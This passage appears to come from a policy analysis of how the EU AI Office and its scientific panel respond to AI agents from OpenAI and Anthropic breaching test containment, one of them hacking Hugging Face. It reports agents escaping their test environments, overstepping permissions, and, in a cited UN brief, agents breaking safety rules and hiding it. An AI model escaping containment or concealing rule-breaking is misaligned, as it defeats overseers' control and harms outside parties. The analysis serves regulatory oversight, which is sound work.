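The summary doesn't name any experts, so these could be the views of the whole panel or of a few members. The two breaches are decent evidence for the first concern, at least for the two companies involved. The second is very hard to check from outside, but a regulator can ask about it, and the AI Office soon did. The third is much broader, and checking it would require running the same tests on several generations of models. The summary doesn't mention any such data.

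### What the AI Office asked the two companies

The European Commission described the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in its notice of 25 November. The AI Office asked them about:

- all instances in which their models had breached containment, meaning the barriers that should keep a model inside its test environment;
- whether any of these had affected the EU;
- what the companies had changed as a result in their risk assessment and in their safety and security practices.

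The notice doesn't specify which of these questions came from the panel. The first matches the experts' worry about unreported incidents, so it could well have been theirs, but an official who had read the news might also have thought of it.

A company that volunteers information can choose which cases to describe, but it risks a fine if it leaves one out of its answer to a formal request for all instances.

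The answers will be comparable only if both companies count the same things. Suppose an agent finds a password during a test and uses it to open a file elsewhere on the company's own network, without reaching the internet. One company might count that as a breach of containment and report 40 cases, while another might count only agents that got online and report three. The second company would look safer even if its agents had behaved the same way. The AI Office could have prevented this by defining "breach of containment" in its requests, but the requests aren't public, so we don't know whether it did. People who run such tests for a living could improve a question a lot by catching details like this.

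Stanciuc writes that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had hit any organisations based in the EU. The answer matters for the Commission's legal case as well as for measuring the damage. A Commission official has argued that the Act applies to an escaped model if the escape affects the EU market, so the Commission needs evidence that it did.

The third question, about the companies' response, is easier for the Commission to act on. Both companies offer advanced models in Europe and have to manage the risks of those models now, whatever the legal status of a test in May.

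### Formal request or informal advice?

The panel almost certainly contributed its questions as informal advice. The Commission hasn't said so, but it describes them as contributions to "the AI Office's requests", which suggests the Office was already preparing its own requests. A request for assistance would have needed a rapporteur and authorisation from at least one third of the members, and the notice mentions neither.

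The timing also suggests that the panel advised informally, although the dates are confusing. The European Commission says the panel has contributed questions since the special meeting on 9 October. But on the day of that meeting, *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, said the Commission was already demanding information from both companies. By 14 October, Euronews was reporting that the AI Office had sent its requests. If the panel's questions went out in those five days, there was hardly time for 20 members to vote and for the AI Office to complete its assessment, which can take two weeks.

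The AI Office may instead have sent a first set of questions around 9 October and a second set, including the panel's questions, later in the month. That would fit all the reports and would have left more time for the formal procedure, but there would still have been little reason to use that procedure for questions about compliance.

Informal advice was probably the better choice because it let the experts influence the questions within days or weeks, though it doesn't guarantee them access to the answers. The Commission has said it is assessing the answers but hasn't said whether any panel members have read them.

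### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Two provisions exempt work on unreleased models. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The definition of a general-purpose AI model, as reproduced in springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Both exemptions depend on whether the company has released the model, and neither includes a provision for tests that harm someone.

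Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, reads the Act narrowly. He told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". According to Bot Mutiny, he also said that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

The Act's definitions support him. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, for its intended purpose. A company whose agent breaks out of a test hasn't supplied the agent to anybody, and hacking Hugging Face was presumably not the intended purpose of OpenAI's product.

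A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, accepted part of this, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase". But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Euronews noted that Hugging Face operates globally and that the incident affected EU customers. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

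This claim is narrower than Virkkunen's statement that the Act covers the "whole life cycle" of models. She told Reuters that legislators had prepared for new developments by requiring risk assessments, the involvement of outside experts and continued monitoring, according to Dunya News. Read literally, her phrase means the Commission could supervise a test before anything went wrong, but the official said the Commission would not do so.

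The official's reading makes sense as policy. Legislators presumably exempted testing because they expected it to stay inside a company, and that reason no longer applies when an agent attacks someone outside it. EU courts consider a law's purpose as well as its wording. But the wording is an obstacle, because Article 2(8) makes only one exception to the exemption, for planned trials in real-world conditions.

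Another argument doesn't require the Commission to show that an escape ends the exemption. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under this argument, a company would already have duties as a provider, including dealing with risks that arise while it develops its models.

Several parts of the Act support the view that it covers models before their release. Article 55 includes a duty to mitigate risks from a model's development. The preamble calls for evaluating a model, "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", and for reporting serious incidents caused by its "development or use". The duty to notify the Commission about the compute threshold can also arise before training has finished.

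The preamble also limits the exemption for models that a company uses only internally. It says the duties shouldn't apply if the use isn't essential for providing a product or service to others and people's rights "are not affected". An escape that exposed customers' personal data might fail the second condition. But a preamble can only help interpret the articles, not override them.

A company could reply that these duties concern only models that it eventually sells in Europe. If it never released the escaped model there, it could argue that the model isn't a general-purpose AI model under the Act. So it matters which models were involved and when they went on sale. Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models were on the EU market. In September, the Commission wouldn't say which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen.

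The table applies the two readings to four situations. The Commission hasn't given its view on all of them, so some entries are inferences from what the official said.

| Situation | Narrow reading | Commission official's reading |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model misbehaves inside its test environment | Exempt | No enforcement |
| An unreleased model escapes and affects only organisations outside the EU | Exempt | Probably no enforcement |
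| An unreleased model escapes and affects customers in the EU | Exempt | The Act applies |
| A model already on sale in the EU escapes during a new test | The Act probably applies | The Act applies |

The risk-assessment argument looks like the Commission's best option if the company later released the escaped model in the EU. The Commission could ask whether the company had considered the escape before release and what it had done about the cause. For a model that stays in-house, the narrow reading seems stronger on the current text.

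Timing is also a problem, because the companies disclosed both incidents in July, before the Commission's power to impose fines took effect on 2 August. Providers' duties already applied, but a company could argue that a fine for something that happened in June would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that inadequate practices continued after 2 August, which is another reason to ask what the companies have changed.

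The panel has no special authority on how to interpret the Act. But a case about risk assessment would depend partly on the technical question of whether a careful developer should have foreseen that the agent might escape its test environment. Members who have built such environments could say what precautions were normal at the time and whether the company had skipped them. If the company appealed a fine, the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision and could cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

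### The meeting on 23 November

The panel met in Brussels and online on 23 November, the first time members had met in person. The European Commission calls this the second regular meeting, but gives no date for the first in its notice of the meeting or on its page about the panel. The first must have taken place online after the appointments on 1 June, and members must also have attended the special meeting in October remotely.

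In the afternoon, the members discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas:

- evaluations, or how to test what models can do;
- cyber risk;
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, a broad term for harms that depend on how people and institutions use a technology;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control.

Besides evaluations and socio-technical risks, this list covers the same four risks that signatories of the Code of Practice must examine. This is a practical way to divide the work because the AI Office has to judge whether companies' reports on these four risks are good enough, and it could use the panel's advice on each one directly.

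Monitoring and recursive self-improvement, which the panel had discussed in October, don't have their own areas. They would fit under loss of control or evaluations, but the Commission hasn't said where they belong. The same is true of measuring training compute, even though it was one of the eight fields in the call for experts and the systemic-risk category depends on it.

An incident like the one at Hugging Face spans several areas. The agents' ability to break into a platform is a cyber risk, their doing so without permission is a loss-of-control problem, and the failure of the test environment is relevant to how to run evaluations safely. If separate teams handle these areas, they will have to work together to learn much from the case.

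The Commission hasn't announced who will lead each area, what the panel will produce or when. It says only that the panel will develop its work "in the coming months, in close cooperation with the AI Office".

### The companies' replies and a possible investigation

On 4 December, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc's account of the report, the Commission could open them in December, but the decision might slip to January.

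A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic". So when Euronews wrote in October that the EU was investigating the two companies, it must have meant these requests, not formal proceedings.

The statement also confirms that both companies answered, so the Commission hasn't had to deal with a company refusing on the grounds that the Act doesn't cover testing. The companies may have answered without accepting that it does. Their answers aren't public, and neither company immediately responded to Bloomberg's request for comment.

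On 14 October, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. A non-profit has also sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that the company violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. If documents from either case become public, the European Commission could compare them with what the companies told the AI Office.

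A formal investigation would not mean that the Commission had found a breach. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would have to send the company its preliminary findings and give the company a chance to respond. Without a qualified alert, the Commission would decide what role, if any, the panel's members had.

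## Does the panel have the capacity and influence its task needs?

The panel has the expertise to improve the AI Office's work, but its members have too little time to make up for the office's staff shortage. About 40 people work in the unit that supervises the most advanced models, and most of the 60 experts have jobs elsewhere. The panel can't make the AI Office follow its advice, and had published none by early December 2026. By then, a United Nations panel with no power over any AI company had published its findings on the Hugging Face breach.

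### How many people work on enforcement

Just before enforcement began, Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Other counts are close to that. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gave a Commission official's figures of 38 for that unit, 34 for the unit on regulation and compliance, and 145 for the whole AI Office. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported a combined 71 for the two units. In late September, the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

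The safety unit doesn't seem to have grown much during 2026. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen told the European Parliament before enforcement began that the unit already had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds.

The office as a whole has grown, though more slowly than it planned. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff, of whom about 30 were implementing the Act. By autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and wanted to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to about 160, but the office had only 145 in July 2026. Voss had asked for more than 200 people to implement the rules, and the two units that do most of that work have about 72.

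The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget, Soares reported on 30 July. A day later, McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described the expansion as already happening and wrote that the new staff would begin monitoring AI companies. If the budget pays for all 38 posts and they go to the same two units, those units will have about 110 people. The non-profit Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare.

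The office's duties are growing too. In November 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire 53 people for the extra work of centralising enforcement and running a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI products under supervision. The 38 posts may not be for exactly the same jobs, but the smaller number suggests that the Commission has lowered its ambitions.

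Low pay and slow hiring both make recruitment difficult. Transformer found job advertisements with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission didn't announce the appointment until summer 2026.

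The Commission also generally hires only EU citizens. The panel helps get around these obstacles. A professor can join it without moving to Brussels or giving up a better-paid job, and 11 members are nationals of countries outside the EU and the EEA. The AI Office couldn't normally hire Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, but it can ask him for advice.

### How much time the experts can give

Nobody has published how many hours panel members work. If each of the 60 gave two days a month, the total would be 120 days a month, equivalent to about six full-time employees, though meetings and comments on other people's drafts would take up some of that time. Six more experts would be a real help to a unit of 40, but would still leave it far short of 100 people.

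The experts also can't easily take on large projects. Academics usually share such work with doctoral students and assistants, but only the three team members may see a company's confidential records. Testing a model for dangerous hacking skills can take weeks of programming before the first result, and few professors could fit that in alongside their teaching. They could much more easily spend an afternoon telling officials why a company's test is too easy.

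The panel also takes up some of the AI Office's time, because officials help run its secretariat and must answer its formal requests within two weeks. A very active panel could burden a small office, at least at first. Hiring more officials would let the office make better use of the experts it already has.

Alessandro Abate of Oxford is the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and he is also on the Commission's list of panel members. Someone in both roles can tell the panel's experts what officials need. The Act's independence condition doesn't prevent Abate from keeping both, but if he does, he will be helping to run the office's scientific work while belonging to a body that should advise on it independently.

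### Comparison with the UK

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models, had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. It also started with more money, £100 million compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office.

Comparing 250 with 40 exaggerates the difference, because the British figure includes all staff and the European one covers a single unit. It is better to compare technical staff. If most of the AI Office's 40 safety staff are technical, it has between 20 and 40 such people and the UK has roughly two to four times as many, which is still a big gap for a regulator responsible for 27 countries.

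The British institute has an easier job in one respect, because it has no equivalent law to enforce. Its researchers can concentrate on studying models, while AI Office staff also have to review companies' documentation and prepare decisions that will stand up in court. But the AI Office can demand answers and access from companies, so it should spend less time negotiating for them.

Much of the UK's advantage comes from how it hires. The institute pays above the usual civil service rates and accepts people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two AI Office employees moved there in 2025. The EU could adopt some of these hiring practices without changing the AI Act, although it would probably have to change its staff rules.

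### Criticism of the pace of enforcement

Critics began complaining before the Commission could fine anyone. In July, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, said Europe's response to the Hugging Face breach "has been silence", as quoted by Soares. Researchers and civil society groups wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and to Virkkunen asking them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve".

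Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind that letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the office to focus its small staff on the few companies with the most capable models.

In the autumn, according to Uuk's summary of a Politico report, Voss, a member of von der Leyen's own party, said that the Commission's working methods didn't suit a field changing as fast as AI and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. After more than 20 interviews, the New York Times reported that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement, and it called the Act a cautionary tale.

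The Commission's scientific and ethics advisers were more diplomatic, saying in a joint statement of 16 November (the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*) that Europe must expand its capacity to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them.

Virkkunen responded at a conference in the autumn that the EU would keep enforcing its rules, and she called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. In July, a Commission official had told Soares that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. On resources, the Commission can point to the 38 proposed posts.

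The Commission can reasonably defend its pace. Mätzler notes that the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers began. Lawfare compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened a case against X within months but fined no platform in the first year. By that standard, four months without a fine is normal. But the Commission had a larger and more experienced team for online platforms, and a platform's products probably change less in a year than an AI company's do.

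The complaint about resources is harder to answer. The Commission knew two years in advance when its enforcement powers would begin. But the new posts will arrive in 2027 at the earliest, and Touzet's six months end on 2 February.

### Should the panel's advice be binding?

Zenner, who heads Voss's parliamentary office, called the panel "one of Europe’s most influential digital governance bodies" before it had any members. The European Commission calls it "an expert advisory body", which is closer to the role the law gives it.

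The best argument for giving the experts more power is that the Commission is a political body with other interests to protect. In July 2026, it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. The New York Times reported in September that von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical damage. So the Commission might be lenient with a dangerous American model to avoid a trade dispute. Scientists who serve in a personal capacity have less reason to worry about tariffs. If a majority of them could force the AI Office to evaluate a model, officials couldn't quietly drop the matter.

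But whoever decides to restrict a model has to interpret the Act, judge whether the restriction is proportionate and defend it in court, as well as assess the science. The European Parliament can question commissioners in public and dismiss the whole Commission, but it has no such powers over the panel. The EU Court of Justice's 1958 *Meroni* judgment also limited how far EU institutions can delegate discretionary powers to outside bodies, so giving the panel a binding vote might not survive a legal challenge.

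Binding votes would also cause practical problems. Members' ties to AI companies would matter much more if their votes could start an investigation of a competitor, and most members would be voting on company records they couldn't read.

A duty to reply in public would be a better solution. The AI Office would still make the decision, but if it rejected the panel's advice, it would have to say why, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker. This would also make the Commission more accountable, because Parliament can't hold officials responsible for ignoring a warning it has never heard of. But experts may write more cautiously if they expect a company's lawyers to quote them. For urgent warnings, the office could delay publication until the danger had passed.

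The panel can give public advice without new rules. Members could, for example, write an opinion on how companies should isolate agents during tests, using only public information, and the secretariat would have to publish it. The opinion wouldn't be binding. But the Commission can fine a company only for intentional or negligent breaches, and a company that ignored well-known published precautions would find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

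### Influence without formal power

The clearest sign of influence so far is that the AI Office used the panel's questions in its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Uuk, citing the news outlet Rapporteur, adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, which the panel had discussed at its special meeting in October. The question may have come from the experts, but the AI Office could equally have put the subject on the agenda because it already planned to ask.

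The panel could have more lasting influence on the standards the AI Office uses to judge companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the office enforces rules whose key terms the companies still partly define. A company decides what "safe" means for its model, which test result counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. Two companies could both report that their models passed a test for hacking skills, even if one stopped after 50 attempts and the other after 5,000. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without telling companies how to make them.

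Developing a taxonomy would suit the panel well. Its tasks include helping to develop evaluation methods and templates, and it could draft the categories without access to confidential information. If the AI Office then used those categories in its requests for information, every provider would have to answer in the same terms, and the panel would have influenced enforcement without making decisions about individual companies.

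Most of the panel's relationships with other EU bodies are still at an early stage. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, spoke to the member states' representatives on 18 November. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) describes an introduction to the panel and a discussion of how the bodies could work together, but mentions no scientific advice.

### Can the panel keep up?

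The two-week limits for the AI Office's decisions are fairly short for public administration, and most of the delay comes before and after them. According to the European Commission, the panel had held its first regular meeting by early August. It held the second on 23 November, at least 16 weeks later. Leading AI companies released new models only weeks apart that autumn. A company releasing a model every seven weeks would have released at least two between those meetings.

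The panel can meet sooner when it has a reason to, as it did in October, but that special meeting took place about 11 weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The AI Board meets no more often than the panel. If the AI Office refused a panel request in December, member states might not hear about it until the Board's next meeting, which the Commission expects in early March.

Slow procedures do the most harm when the question is about one new model. A request for assistance could take a couple of months, which would be too late for the experts to influence the release, and the company may have replaced the model by then. The records would still be useful, because companies often keep older models on sale and tend to reuse their security and monitoring practices.

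Work on test methods and company practices goes out of date more slowly, so it fits a part-time panel better. But a benchmark that only the best models can solve in January may still be too easy by the summer, so someone has to keep updating it.

Martino Lena mentions that Hungary has proposed a much faster approach, which would put EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. These teams might see a dangerous model before its release, when the panel would usually have only rumours to go on. Placing three people at each of five companies would take 15 staff, more than a third of the current safety unit. Part-time panel members couldn't fill those posts, but they could advise the teams on what to look for.

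### The UN panel and other expert bodies

The United Nations has its own scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members. The UN panel published a brief on the Hugging Face breach on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident and 18 days before the EU panel's special meeting.

In its brief *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws the immediate lesson that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The UN panel is more worried that today's training may produce agents that have their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and then cover it up. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it says that uncertainty about whether one will happen is not evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

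Another useful comparison is the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an established body that advises the Commission. The group responds to requests or chooses its own subjects, and a separate organisation gathers evidence for it. The Ethics Advice Mechanism lists four pieces of advice from the group in 2026, including November's statement on AI.

| | EU scientific panel | UN panel | EU ethics group |
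|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Advise on enforcing the AI Act, mainly for general-purpose models | Report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military, without prescribing policy | Give the Commission ethics advice and policy recommendations |
| Access to company information | Can ask the Commission to demand it; members can test models if the Commission appoints them | No known power to demand it | No known power to demand it |
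| Published work on AI in autumn 2026 | No opinions | Brief on the Hugging Face breach | Advice on neuro-AI; joint statement on AI governance |
| Link to enforcement | Advises and can formally alert the authority that imposes fines | Informs a UN dialogue on AI governance | None; the Commission decides how to use the advice |

The comparison is a bit unfair to the EU panel, which was less than four months old when the UN brief came out and will often have to be more careful about what it publishes. The other two bodies write about general questions, so they run little risk of exposing a company's secrets or damaging a legal case.

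That doesn't explain why the EU panel has published nothing. The UN panel shows that part-time experts can assess a major incident in public within about two months. It is also more independent of the institution it serves, because its secretariat doesn't direct its scientific work and its findings don't need UN approval. The EU panel's secretariat belongs to the Commission, which also picks the team for each task.

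The EU panel has an advantage over the UN experts because its questions can be put to a company under threat of a fine. While the UN experts could conclude that OpenAI had neglected basic security, the EU panel could find out which precautions were missing, whether OpenAI has since added them and whether other companies have the same weakness, provided the AI Office lets it read the answers.
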